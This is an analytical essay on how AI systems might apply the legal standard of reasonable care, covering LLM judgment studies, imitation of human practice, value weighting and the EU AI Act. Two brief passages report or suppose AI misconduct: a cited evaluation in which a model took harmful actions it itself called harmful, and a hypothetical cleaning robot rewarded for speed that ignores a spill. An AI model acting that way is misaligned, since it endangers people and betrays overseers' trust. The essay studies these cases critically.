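Patel and colleagues found very uniform answers when they used one fixed wording for each question. Other researchers have varied the wording, the model or the date. Most of their work concerns the ordinary meaning of words in statutes and contracts, so it is only indirectly relevant to reasonableness. But an adviser whose answers depend on irrelevant details would be unreliable in either task.

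Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an event focused on experiments by Carissa Chen, a graduate student in economics and law. She put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that the same model could give a different answer to the same question a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also changed the answers. For instance, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced whether it classified a tomato as a vegetable.

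Chen suggests using this instability to identify clear cases. If many models give the same answer however the question is worded, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the case is probably clear. Nobody has yet checked whether the uniform answers in Patel and colleagues' study stay the same when the questions are reworded. If the models are reproducing memorized statutes, their answers might stay the same and still not reflect what people think is reasonable.

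*Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 hypothetical disputes about the wording of insurance contracts and compared their answers with existing human answers. The researchers asked about each dispute in nine systematically different ways. The models' judgments changed with small differences in the question and correlated poorly with human judgments.

Models can also disagree sharply with each other when a question depends on a contested value. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. Economists often approve of this, while people who think a promise creates a moral duty often do not. The study covered 158,388 decisions. According to Vanderbilt Law School's article on the paper, when the prompt did not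 tell the models to act as an attorney, the rate at which they recommended breaking the contract ranged from 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 100% for GPT-5. Adding that instruction moved some models toward breaking the contract and others away from it.

Rizner and Krzus conclude that choosing a model for legal work means choosing among philosophies of contract law. Their results also limit what anyone can infer from the uniformity Patel and colleagues measured. Models can agree on a landlord's 24 hours, for which there is a familiar number, and split almost completely over whether profit justifies breaking a promise. A company that asked only one model couldn't tell these cases apart, because the answer would look settled in both.

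The models tested by Patel and colleagues, by Arbel, and by Posner and Saran date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. But more capable models do not necessarily judge more like people. In Posner and Saran's work, GPT-5 followed formal law at least as strictly as the older GPT-4o.

### From a survey to a case

A person and a model could agree on a general standard of reasonableness and still judge a particular case differently, as two people could. Suppose five minutes is a reasonable time for clearing up a spill, according to both a model and a survey of shoppers. In the case before the court, the oil was on the floor for eight minutes, and the only employee who could have cleared it up was looking after an injured child. A customer says she told the cashier about the spill, and the cashier denies it. A juror who accepts the five-minute figure still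 has to decide whom to believe, whether helping the child excuses the delay, and whether the shop should have had more staff on a Saturday.

Arbel's experiments come closer to a real case because they test how judgments respond to changes in the facts. But they change only one or two facts at a time and state them clearly. Ten facts that may each be present or absent produce 1,024 possible cases. A model that matches people in four of them could still differ in many of the rest, especially if the effect of one fact depends on another. An injured child might excuse an eight-minute delay in a small shop but not in one with twenty employees.

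*JusticeAxis* (2026) tries to test more of this process. It gives an AI judge the established facts of a criminal case, the relevant statute and information about what courts have done in comparable circumstances. The AI judge must support every element of the offense with an established fact. *JusticeAxis* notes that the same facts and statute can lead to different outcomes once a court considers the seriousness of the offense, aggravating and mitigating factors, and local practice. The test still leaves out settling the facts, which may be the hardest part of a dispute between a customer and a cashier.

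Judges must also give reasons. Posner argues that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. People's stated reasons can be wrong too. Participants in Jaeger's landslide experiment said the barn's value had influenced them when it had not. A survey that collects only numbers cannot show whether a person and a model reached the same answer for the same reasons. If their reasons differed, their answers may differ in the next case.

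### From judging to acting

A model that judges every case as a jury would might still act carelessly, because when it acts it has to notice risks that nobody has asked it about. A model that runs a shop's cleaning robot, for example, has to detect spilled oil while doing something else, recognize that a customer could fall, and interrupt its task. If its developer rewarded it mainly for finishing the morning's cleaning on time, it might drive past the puddle, even though it would call a human employee negligent for doing so.

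Researchers have already seen such a gap between judgment and conduct in testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model took harmful actions of a kind it often described as harmful when researchers asked about them separately.

Careful conduct doesn't always require good judgment of cases. A robot that stops beside every puddle, switches on a warning light and calls an employee would prevent most falls, even if it couldn't predict how a jury would judge an eight-minute delay. To find out whether the robot takes reasonable care, its developer would have to test how it responds to a real spill, such as oil on a shop floor.

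## Should AI imitate human practice?

A developer who tests how a cleaning robot responds to spilled oil needs something to compare its response with, and the response of careful people is an obvious choice. Imitation is more plausible if the robot copies what people judge to be right rather than what they do. Many drivers text at the wheel, for example, but most of them would probably call another driver careless for doing it.

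In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes that AI researchers make the reasonable person an explicit goal. Rane distinguishes this person from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. Intelligence and reasonableness are separate qualities, and researchers have mostly measured intelligence. They count a model's errors but seldom ask whether a person could have understood the error and worked around it. For example, shoppers can imagine a robot missing a thin film of clear oil, but not one polishing the oil into the floor because it looks like wax.

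### The case for imitation

People plan around what they expect of others. A shopper who sees an employee standing by a puddle assumes that someone is dealing with it, and will be safer if that assumption also holds for a robot. Rane points out that few disputes reach a court, which suggests that people's shared sense of reasonable conduct usually works. This is weak evidence, since many injured people can't afford to sue, but daily life would be very difficult without some such agreement.

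Shared expectations also make a machine's conduct easier to contest. A customer who slips can argue that any careful employee would have blocked off the aisle, and a jury can assess that argument without knowing how the robot works. It would be much harder to argue that the robot's software gave safety a weight of 0.58 when it should have been 0.61.

Imitation also treats like cases alike. The oil is just as dangerous whether the shop sends a robot or a person, so the customer's protection shouldn't depend on which one it sends. Rane uses the haystack case, *Vaughan v Menlove*, in which Menlove's poor judgment did not excuse him, to argue that a model's reputation for erratic behavior should not excuse the company that deploys it.

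Another advantage of imitation is that the developer doesn't seem to have to choose the values. Nobody elected a robotics company to decide how much of an employee's time should be spent to prevent a broken hip. Arbel adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and no central planner has all of it. People who have mopped floors for years know things about spills that legislators and engineers don't, and their judgments reflect this knowledge even if they couldn't write it down.

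### Majority patterns as evidence

A court might also use a model's imitation of people as evidence of what people consider reasonable. In *Majoritarian Signals*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) build on the tendency of generative models to reproduce whatever is most common in their training data. They and their colleagues once trained an image model on 10,000 pictures that each contained either two or ten circles. The model then generated 1,000 new pictures, some with other numbers of circles, but two and ten were by far the most common. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren think this tendency, which computer scientists often treat as bias, can help a court determine what most people believe or expect.

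Courts have few good ways to find out what ordinary people consider reasonable. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a judge had to decide whether anyone could reasonably have taken a television commercial as a serious offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. She had no survey of the commercial's teenage audience, and she decided that nobody could. Arbel cites one estimate that a survey costs the US government $65,000, and others that a full mock trial costs $50,000 or more. A model can answer thousands of questions for far less.

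Evidence of what people think is more useful for some legal questions than for others. Arbel divides standards into three groups. Some are descriptive, such as whether an advertisement would mislead ordinary consumers, and this evidence bears directly on them. Others are normative, such as the Hand formula, and popular opinion cannot settle them. The third group, which includes negligence, combines the two, so a model could inform the descriptive part while a judge or jury decides the rest.

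Hacohen and Elkin-Koren are also cautious about negligence. They quote a Wisconsin court that in 1931 based due care on the standards of "the great mass of mankind", but they note that common practice is not decisive in tort law and that using models here raises methodological problems. They develop their proposal in detail only for contracts and copyright, and even there they treat a majority pattern merely as evidence.

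Arbel suggests that each side should know which model the judge consulted and how the judge worded the question, and be able to propose alternatives. Otherwise, a shop's lawyer could try twenty wordings and show the court the most favorable one. With that safeguard, a model's answer could be a useful check. A judge who departs from what most people think would at least know it and have a reason to explain why.

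### What people do and what they ought to do

An old objection to imitation is that common practice may be bad. Judge Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without radios. It helps to imitate people's judgments instead of their conduct. Tobia found that people's idea of a reasonable amount usually lies between the average and the ideal, so an AI that imitates their judgments also picks up some of their ideals.

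But people's judgments also follow practice. Participants in Jaeger's (2021) experiments were more lenient when few others took a precaution, so a model that copied them would tend to excuse a whole industry for leaving out a cheap safety device. Judgments can also be badly wrong for generations. Rane mentions a time when people would have thought it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer.

The best reply is that any alternative to imitation also needs a source of values, and a developer who overrides public opinion may be wrong too. Courts and legislatures can correct a bad custom, and a robot can follow the correction. This is a good reason for a developer to start from human judgments, but imitation then depends on courts and legislatures doing more than following custom themselves.

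### Which people?

A developer who wants an AI system to imitate people has to choose which people. Shop managers might accept eight minutes as a reasonable time to clear up a spill, while customers in their eighties might not. Judges, jurors and safety engineers could each give a different answer. Rane gives the example of drones that look for poachers in African national parks. Farmers along the edge of a park often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory may not distinguish these farmers from poachers.

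The law often specifies whose judgment counts. Jurors usually decide whether a shop was negligent, and courts compare a doctor's conduct with that of other doctors. When an advertisement targets children or the elderly, the US Federal Trade Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An AI system that imitates human judgment can follow these choices where they exist, although Arbel warns that models become less reliable as the group gets narrower.

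Developers have to choose where the law gives no answer, which weakens the claim that imitation spares them from choosing values. They also influence the result less obviously. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and inoffensive. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite research showing that this training can substantially change the majority patterns in the model's answers. Patel and colleagues found a slight tilt toward white, male, older and more educated people, which probably no developer intended.

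### Losing the disagreement

Suppose 60% of people think eight minutes is too long to leave oil on a shop floor. If a hundred customers brought similar claims and a different person decided each one, about 60 would win. If one model decided them all by giving the majority's answer, all 100 would win. And if support for the customers fell to 49%, they would all lose.

Some of the variation that the model removes is only luck or prejudice, and customers who would have lost because of it have little reason to want it kept. But disagreement helps a standard develop. Conflicting verdicts show shops that their practice is open to challenge, and give appeal courts competing arguments to choose between. A minority view is less likely to become the majority view if it never wins a case.

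A model could preserve the split by deciding at random, in favor of the customer 60% of the time. That would reproduce how often people decide each way but not their reasons, and a customer who lost could fairly object that the decision was random. An adviser would do better to report the disagreement. A manager learns more from hearing that 40% of people would accept eight minutes and 60% would not than from hearing only that it is too long.

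### A rule nobody enacted

When people apply a standard separately, their decisions can differ, but a model that gives the same answer millions of times can have the effect of a rule. For instance, nearly all the models in Patel and colleagues' study gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. If a property website gave that advice to a million landlords, 24 hours would become their working rule, even for tenants who work nights or are seriously ill.

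A legislature could enact the same rule, but it would have to debate and publish it, and voters could press for its repeal. Voters have no such say over a model's answer. The developer may not know that the model has settled on a rule, and an update could change it overnight. Using models from several companies would not necessarily help, since the models in the study came from six companies and still agreed. Patel and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and similar training methods may explain the agreement.

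Courts have sometimes refused to let a judge turn a standard into a number. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about 7.5 on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed, holding that reasonable doubt is "inherently qualitative". Rane uses the case to warn researchers against reducing such standards to a simple measurement.

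This objection has two good replies. First, a common situation may need a rule. On Kaplow's account, the more often a law applies, the more worthwhile it is to settle its content in advance, and a bad rule that affects everyone is easier to notice than a million scattered mistakes. Second, one model can give different answers in different circumstances. It could recommend a week's notice when a tenant is seriously ill and none when a pipe bursts. Rane mentions legal scholars who expect the distinction between rules and standards to disappear once algorithms can consider all the circumstances of each case.

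The second reply shows that a standard need not become rigid when it is applied at scale. But the model still replaces many people who applied the standard independently, so if it gives too little weight to illness, it will do so in every home. The first reply works only if people can find out what the rule is. A developer could answer much of the objection by testing where the model draws its lines, publishing them, and changing them when a court or legislature disagrees.

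### Learning from its own decisions

Imitation could also change the practice it copies. For example, a record might contain 1,000 decisions about spills, 100 by people and 900 by a model. If 60 of the people accept a five-minute delay, and the model always gives the majority's answer, 96% of the recorded decisions accept the delay, compared with 60% of those made by people. If all 100 people later decided that five minutes was too long, 90% of the decisions in a new record made the same way would still accept it, and a model trained on that record would not learn that people now rejected the delay.

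Even without this feedback, training data can lag behind the world. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren report that in 2022 only 3% of an image model's pictures of judges showed women, though more than a third of American judges were women. They warn that using systems that extend past judgments into the future risks confusing what is with what ought to be, and so making social change harder.

Developers could label the machine's decisions, leave them out of the training data, and regularly collect new judgments from people. That would prevent the error in the example above, but it would not fully separate people's judgments from the machine's, because people judge care partly by what others do. If robots in ten thousand shops leave oil for five minutes, five minutes will start to seem normal to jurors too. Human institutions also tend to repeat their past decisions. Courts follow precedent, for example,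 but they can overrule a precedent and explain why.

### When a machine can do better

Human practice reflects human limits. A five-minute delay may be reasonable for an employee who can't watch every aisle at once. But a robot connected to cameras might detect the oil in two seconds, and it would be strange to let it wait five minutes because a person would have needed that long. Responding faster places almost no burden on the robot, so even a small reduction in risk would justify it under the Hand formula.

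Rane treats the human standard as a minimum. Police algorithms, for example, should face at least the same limits as officers and ideally many more. Rane also accepts that imitation is the wrong aim for systems that play Go or predict protein structures, which are valuable because they find solutions people would not. For machines that can injure people, though, a minimum fits the argument about like cases. The customer should get at least the protection that a careful employee would give, and the shop can give more without contradicting that argument.

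The law can demand more of a machine without a new standard. Reasonable care depends on the circumstances, which include what the machine can detect and do. They also include its weaknesses. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), an employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater, and ran back inside, causing an explosion. Nobody could have predicted the burning rat, but the company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable. Rane argues that a company that knows its AI sometimes behaves erratically can likewise foresee harm, even if it cannot predict the particular failure.

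A demanding standard can discourage the use of safer machines. If shops had to pay for every fall that a perfect robot would have prevented, some would keep using slower human employees, and more customers might fall. This risk is a reason to choose the level of care carefully, but it doesn't justify setting it at the human level.

### Judging is not a survey

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) objects to imitation even when it is accurate. It mainly criticizes using language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of legal texts. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at them, which would lengthen his sentence. Judge Kevin Newsom asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning. Their answers consistently included physical force as a requirement, which matched his own view that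 the longer sentence should not apply.

Pruss and Allen argue that ordinary meaning is not a fact that judges discover. Judges look for what a reasonable reader would understand, and they have to decide which parts of the context that reader would consider. Using a model still requires these choices, but the engineers who built it make some of them instead of judges, and those choices are harder to see.

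They also argue that a judge has a duty to decide the case. A judge would fail in that duty by handing the decision to a panel of the public, to a model that perfectly predicted the panel's answer, or to a coin flip, even though a coin has no biases. Pruss and Allen expect judges to use models as a flawed source of evidence about words, but insist that no judge should let a model decide whether someone broke the law. Newsom himself wrote that judges should not apply a model's answer mechanically.

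The point about values applies even more clearly to "reasonable care", which is openly evaluative. The point about popular opinion is less straightforward, because negligence law often does let ordinary people decide. But unlike 100 survey respondents who read a paragraph about the spill, jurors hear both sides, see the witnesses, discuss the evidence with one another and take responsibility for a verdict about one particular customer and one particular shop.

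The duty to decide belongs to judges, so this part of the argument does not apply to every use of AI. A cleaning robot is not deciding anyone's case, and a manager who asks a model what jurors would probably think has good reason to want an accurate prediction.

### Verdicts, reasons and procedure

A developer could build a system to reach the same verdicts as people, to apply the reasons people give, or to follow the kind of procedure a court uses. Verdicts are the easiest to copy and check, and they can reveal influences that people don't report. But most of the objections to imitation apply fully to copied verdicts, which carry over careless customs and human limits. A system that returns the majority's verdict also removes disagreement and repeats one answer everywhere. Copied verdicts are most useful for prediction, such as when a shop wants to know whether it would lose in court.

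Reasons adapt to new situations better than verdicts do. If five minutes was acceptable because nobody could have noticed the oil sooner, that reason doesn't apply to a robot that noticed it in two seconds. Copying reasons therefore largely avoids the objection that machines have greater abilities. It also makes rigid rules less dangerous, because the reason helps identify exceptions, and it lets people criticize a bad custom by attacking the argument for it. But copying reasons doesn't settle whose reasons to copy. Jurors rarely give any, judges' opinions may leave out what influenced them, and Jaeger's participants were wrong about their own. A system could also learn to give respectable reasons for decisions it reached in some other way.

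Imitating procedure means giving notice, hearing the people affected, consulting several independent decision-makers, recording dissent and allowing an appeal. This best answers the objections about disagreement, outdated practice and whose judgment counts, provided the participants really differ. Arbel reviews research in which groups of language models behaved somewhat like groups of people, but twelve copies of one model would not bring twelve people's experience to a case. A simulated hearing would also not satisfy Pruss and Allen, because the judge would still have handed over the decision.

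A full procedure is also too slow for a robot that has just found oil on the floor. The shop could carry one out beforehand by asking employees, customers and a safety engineer how the robot should respond to different kinds of spill, and publishing the resulting instructions. The robot could then act within seconds, and anyone who was hurt could challenge the instructions it had followed.

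## Should AI put competing values on one scale?

Employees, customers and a safety engineer who write a cleaning robot's instructions may all agree that oil on the floor is dangerous but disagree about how much cleaning time a slightly lower chance of a fall is worth. Commensuration, or putting competing values on one scale, would settle this by calculation, as the Hand formula does for precautions. Its supporters, who need not think that a broken hip is like a sum of money, argue that anyone with limited time and money for safety already makes such tradeoffs and should make them openly.

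### Two decisions about safety

Suppose a transport department spends $20 million a year on barriers at railway crossings, which prevent two deaths a year. It turns down a street-lighting program that would cost the same and prevent ten. If only deaths matter here, paying for the barriers implies that preventing a death is worth at least $10 million, and rejecting the lighting implies that it is worth less than $2 million, so no single value fits both decisions. Moving the money from barriers to lighting would save eight more lives a year at no extra cost.

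The department may never have noticed this, especially if different officials made the two decisions. Writing the values down exposes the inconsistency and gives critics something specific to dispute. A defender of the barriers could reply that crashes at crossings also injure train passengers, who can do nothing to protect themselves. That might justify spending somewhat more to prevent each death at crossings, but the department would have to explain why the difference should be fivefold.

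The claim that every choice implies a rate of exchange is a little too strong. One choice gives only a limit on the rate, since a department that buys the barriers might have been willing to pay more than $10 million. If two options are on a par, choosing one may not imply any rate. The argument is most convincing for someone who makes many similar decisions from one budget, because inconsistent decisions then save fewer lives for the same money. The developer of a robot that works in ten thousand shops is in much the same position.

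### The value of a statistical life

Government departments that compare safety measures often use a standard figure for preventing one death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. It comes from studies of how people trade money against small risks to themselves. In the United States, many of these studies look at wages. Suppose workers in one job face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in safer jobs. The value of a statistical life is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

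$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

Each year, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Other researchers survey people about what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. At that value both the barriers and the lighting are worth buying, and a department that can afford only one should choose the lighting.

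The figure estimates what people would give up for many small reductions in risk, before anyone knows who would otherwise die. It is not the worth of any particular person's life. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $10 million to be killed. The figure also doesn't determine how much a bereaved family should receive or how much to spend on rescuing a trapped miner.

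Even for that purpose it has weaknesses. Workers may not know the risks of a job, or may have no better job to go to. Richer people can pay more for safety, so a regulator who used separate figures by income would spend more on protecting the rich. Regulators usually apply one average figure to everyone, which is a moral decision, not a result of the wage studies. Adjusting the figure for age has been more controversial. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped using a calculation that valued preventing the death of someone over 70 at 37% less than preventing a younger adult's, after protests against what critics called a "senior death discount". The episode supports the case for stating values openly, because the protesters could see the discount and object to it.

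### Other sources of weights

Wage studies can't measure how much privacy or dignity is worth, so researchers who want machines to weigh such values have taken the priorities from other sources. The simplest source is the programmer. Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience next and the robot's own survival last. Every few seconds, the software predicted the results of the robot's plan and gave a negative score to any that broke a law, with the worst score for harm to a person. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the robot by giving it goals that conflicted with the laws. Nallur warns that a small coding error, even a typo, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

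Anderson and Anderson, with a colleague, designed a medical program in 2006 that derived general rules for prioritizing conflicting duties from training cases. It started from what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which bind a person unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. These included respecting a patient's choices and doing the patient good. The designers wanted rules that trained medical ethicists would accept. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, for instance, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, because a patient who doesn't foresee the consequences of refusing isn't making a fully autonomous choice.

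Whoever chose the cases and the right answers was in effect deciding how much autonomy should count, even though nobody had to put a number on it. The nurse could ignore the program's advice. According to Nallur, it was a proof of concept that its designers never tested with users in a real setting.

*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) treats a legal rule as a preference between values that holds only under certain conditions, without numerical weights. For example, health outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. The values come from a theory by Lomfeld, a legal philosopher who compared the arguments that lawyers and legislators use in different legal systems. The theory opposes freedom to security and utility to equality, and divides these four into eight narrower principles, such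 as efficiency and fairness.

LogiKEy is a method for writing such theories in formal logic. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, can then work out what follows from them. Benzmüller and colleagues tried this on well-known disputes about who owns a wild animal, such as when one person was chasing it and another caught it. The proof assistant could verify that an outcome followed from the facts and the preferences, and could identify the values that justified it. It could not check whether the preferences were right. Leaving out numbers avoids false precision but leaves some questions open. If several minor values together conflict with a major one, a person has to supply a further preference to determine which side wins.

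In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues use rankings and then turn them into scores. They distinguish case-by-case balancing, which settles only the dispute at hand, from definitional balancing, which also produces a rule for later cases, such as which kinds of insult justify damages. Definitional balancing suits developers because they have to assess a system before anyone uses it.

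In the method Ferrigno and colleagues propose, a developer lists the situations in which people will use the system, ranks the rights at stake in each, and notes which rights the system would promote or harm. The right that prevails adds points to the score, and rights that are harmed reduce it. In a ranking of *y* rights, the right in position *x* counts for *y*/*x* points.

In one example from Ferrigno and colleagues, a developer trains an AI system on patients' records without consent during a deadly pandemic. They rank privacy above public health, so the harm to privacy subtracts 2/1 = 2 points, the benefit to public health adds 2/2 = 1, and the total is −1. With the ranking reversed, the system would gain 2 points and lose 1, for a total of +1. The reversed ranking is reasonable, since they write elsewhere in the same chapter that health is more important than data protection when someone's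 life is in danger. The result therefore depends on a ranking that the developer has to supply. It also depends on how many rights the developer lists, because the top-ranked right counts for two points in a list of two and five points in a list of five. Ferrigno and colleagues use invented examples and leave a complete formal model for later work.

Words such as "distressed" raise a different difficulty because they apply by degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) consider a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them if the user is dressed, but if the user is undressed it should refuse unless the user is highly distressed. The paper uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The user might score a skirt at 0.5, a shirt at 0.4 and socks at 0.1, and count as dressed at a total of 0.8 or more.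 A skirt and a shirt would then be enough, at 0.9, but a shirt and socks would not, at 0.5.

For distress, the robot applies a set of rules about age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each rule points to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress, and the robot averages these values, giving more weight to the rules that fit the user's readings better. If one rule for medium distress fits to degree 0.55 and one for high distress to degree 0.45, the result is

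(0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635.

Assadi and Inverardi's own illustration gives the same figure, which is above their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. The user chooses the scores for clothing, but Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for distress. They have not tried the system with patients. The rule already gives high distress priority over privacy, so the fuzzy logic only determines whether the distress is high enough and doesn't weigh the two against each other.

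None of these projects shows that its priorities are right. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory to program and no settled way to validate the result. Researchers often give a system a dilemma and count it as a success if it resolves the dilemma as they intended. This test can reveal a programming error, but a system will still pass if its designers have misjudged the importance of privacy.

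### Whose numbers?

A developer who gives safety 60% of the weight in a robot's decisions makes a choice for every customer of every shop that uses it, and none of those customers gave the developer that authority. Leaving the weight unstated would not solve the problem, because the robot would still stop for some puddles and not for others. A better remedy is for a regulator to set and publish the weight, or limits on it. The official value of a statistical life has some authority of this kind, but a government department adopts it for a limited purpose, to compare public safety measures. That does not by itself entitle a shop to use the same figure to decide how much danger to impose on its customers for profit.

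Critics also say that numbers hide judgment. When cameras score 6.6 and patrols 6.2, the scores look like measurements, although someone chose what to rate, the ratings and the weights. A developer who wants the cameras to score higher can adjust the weights until they do. An official can also hide judgment in words, by saying only that they duly considered all the circumstances. With numbers, an outsider can at least change an assumption and recalculate the scores.

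Developers can make this easier by reporting results for a range of values, as with the weights for cameras and patrols. If the defensible values of a statistical life run from $10 million to $13 million, a safety device that costs $8 million for each death it prevents is worth buying. If the range starts at $5 million instead, the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the developer should say so.

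Some claims do not seem to be quantities. On a single scale, small benefits to many people can add up to a justification for seriously wronging one person. If filming customers in changing rooms prevented enough falls, for example, a weighted sum would recommend it. But a customer could fairly reply that her right not to be filmed undressed doesn't depend on how many falls the cameras prevent.

Designers can respond by treating some rights as constraints, which any action must meet before the system compares its costs and benefits. Nallur notes that a system that satisfies its constraints is mathematically certain never to reach the states they forbid. Constraints work well for banning cameras in changing rooms, but less well for physical safety, because a robot that must never expose anyone to any risk of injury could not move. Somebody has to decide how much risk violates the right, which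 is a question of degree, as it was for the Kantian accounts of reasonable care.

### What happens when a law leaves out cost

A law that tells developers to ignore cost, so as to avoid putting a price on safety, could leave it unclear when they have taken enough precautions. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how this happened with medical devices. European law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while an international standard allowed them to consider cost as well, though with a heavy weighting toward safety. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a revised standard left no "room for economic considerations" in Europe. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop adding precautions, since another is always possible.

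Some consultants advised manufacturers to use a separate document if they wanted to consider the economic impact of risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino interpret this as advice to conceal cost-benefit analyses, and they worry that AI developers would do the same. The evidence is thin because it shows what a few consultants recommended, not what manufacturers did, and a company might have innocent reasons to keep its business risks in another file. But manufacturers do have an incentive to conceal these analyses. None can spend without limit, and one that may not mention cost has to give some other reason for not spending more.

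Certifiers came to accept the reason that a device matched the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that in medical regulation this phrase means something close to current good practice in the industry. If they are right, a duty that sounded much stricter than reasonable care became in practice a duty to follow a good custom.

The question came up again when the European Union wrote its AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" systems such as those that affect people's access to jobs or education. The Commission's 2021 draft also required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which the remaining risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". A developer could then consider how likely and how serious a harm was, what a precaution would cost, and whether it would make the system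 less useful. For example, lowering the power of an electrosurgical device reduces the risk, but lowering it too far stops the device from working. Reasonableness can also be the stricter test, because a system that is as safe as possible may still do too little good to justify the remaining risk.

The final Act adopts only part of the Parliament's wording. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires developers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It omits "reasonably" before "judged" and mentions neither cost nor who should do the judging. But it covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it requires "appropriate" measures.

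Lawyers disagree about whether this wording allows developers to compare costs and benefits. Suppose extra testing would cost a company $5 million and reduce the share of qualified applicants that its hiring software wrongly rejects from 1% to 0.99%. The testing is technically feasible, so on a strict reading the company must do it. A lawyer who stressed the words "reasonably" and "appropriate" could argue that it doesn't have to. Developers must use numbers on either reading, because the Act requires them to test high-risk systems against probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

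Fraser and Bello y Villarino also recommended detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people these systems affect. That advice makes sense on either reading, because calling a risk acceptable is a value judgment. The Parliament's version would have involved outside experts and stakeholders in reducing risks where relevant, but the final article omits this.

### Instructions computed from a law's purpose

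The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have proposed a much more ambitious use of calculation. They think computers will eventually turn a law's purpose into "microdirectives", precise instructions for each person in each situation. A legislature might ask for fewer road injuries without much delay. A system that had learned how weather, traffic and driving experience affect crashes would then work out the best speed for each driver. A driver's dashboard might show a limit of 43 mph on a wet Tuesday evening and 58 mph on a dry Sunday morning. Microdirectives would thus combine the certainty of a rule with the flexibility of a standard.

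A computer can pursue a goal only if someone has defined it exactly. The goal "fewer injuries without much delay" doesn't determine a speed until somebody decides how many hours of delay are worth accepting to prevent a broken leg. Legislators can avoid that decision by writing "reasonable", but with microdirectives they would have to make it themselves or leave it to the system's designers, whose choice would then bind every driver.

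The designers might also change a legal standard to compute it. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, points out that lawyers interpret reasonable care in several ways, some more like rules than others. Few lawyers equate it with average conduct, but that interpretation is comparatively cheap to program, so people who want to automate the law have a reason to favor it. In Sheppard's extreme example, courts could automate their work today at very little cost if people were willing to settle lawsuits by spinning a wheel of fortune. How soon machines can apply the law therefore depends partly on how far people are willing to lower their standards. Sheppard expects better technology to make the mainstream interpretations cheaper to program. Language models have probably begun to do this, because they can read a full description of an accident.

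When jurors decide whether someone took reasonable care, ordinary people deliberate together and exercise public power. Sheppard argues that replacing them with a machine would eliminate this long-valued form of participatory and deliberative democracy. That loss would occur even if the machine always reached the right result. Microdirectives raise the same concern, because drivers who follow a number on the dashboard take no part in deciding what drivers owe one another.

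This is an argument against replacing jurors, not against every use of weights. A cleaning robot that weighs the danger of a puddle against the harm of a delay doesn't replace a juror, and a jury can later decide whether the robot's weights were reasonable. The argument is also weaker in the many countries where professional judges decide negligence cases alone. A regulator could increase public participation by asking a panel of citizens to choose the robot's weights. But the panel would be deciding about spills in general and wouldn't hear from the customer who fell, as a jury would.

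## When should AI leave the decision to a person?

Even if a panel of citizens has chosen a cleaning robot's weights, the robot will meet situations the panel never considered. For example, it might find spilled oil next to a customer who has fainted. A safety barrier would keep shoppers out of the oil but slow down the paramedics. The robot could call an employee and leave the tradeoff to her, because she may judge the situation better or have decision-making authority that the robot lacks.

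### Better judgment or authority?

These reasons can favor asking different people. A doctor usually knows better than a patient whether an antibiotic will work, but a competent adult has the right to refuse it. A medical AI should therefore ask the doctor when it is unsure of a diagnosis and the patient when it needs a decision about treatment. As the AI improves, it has less reason to ask the doctor, but even if it diagnosed better than any doctor, it would have no right to treat a patient against her will.

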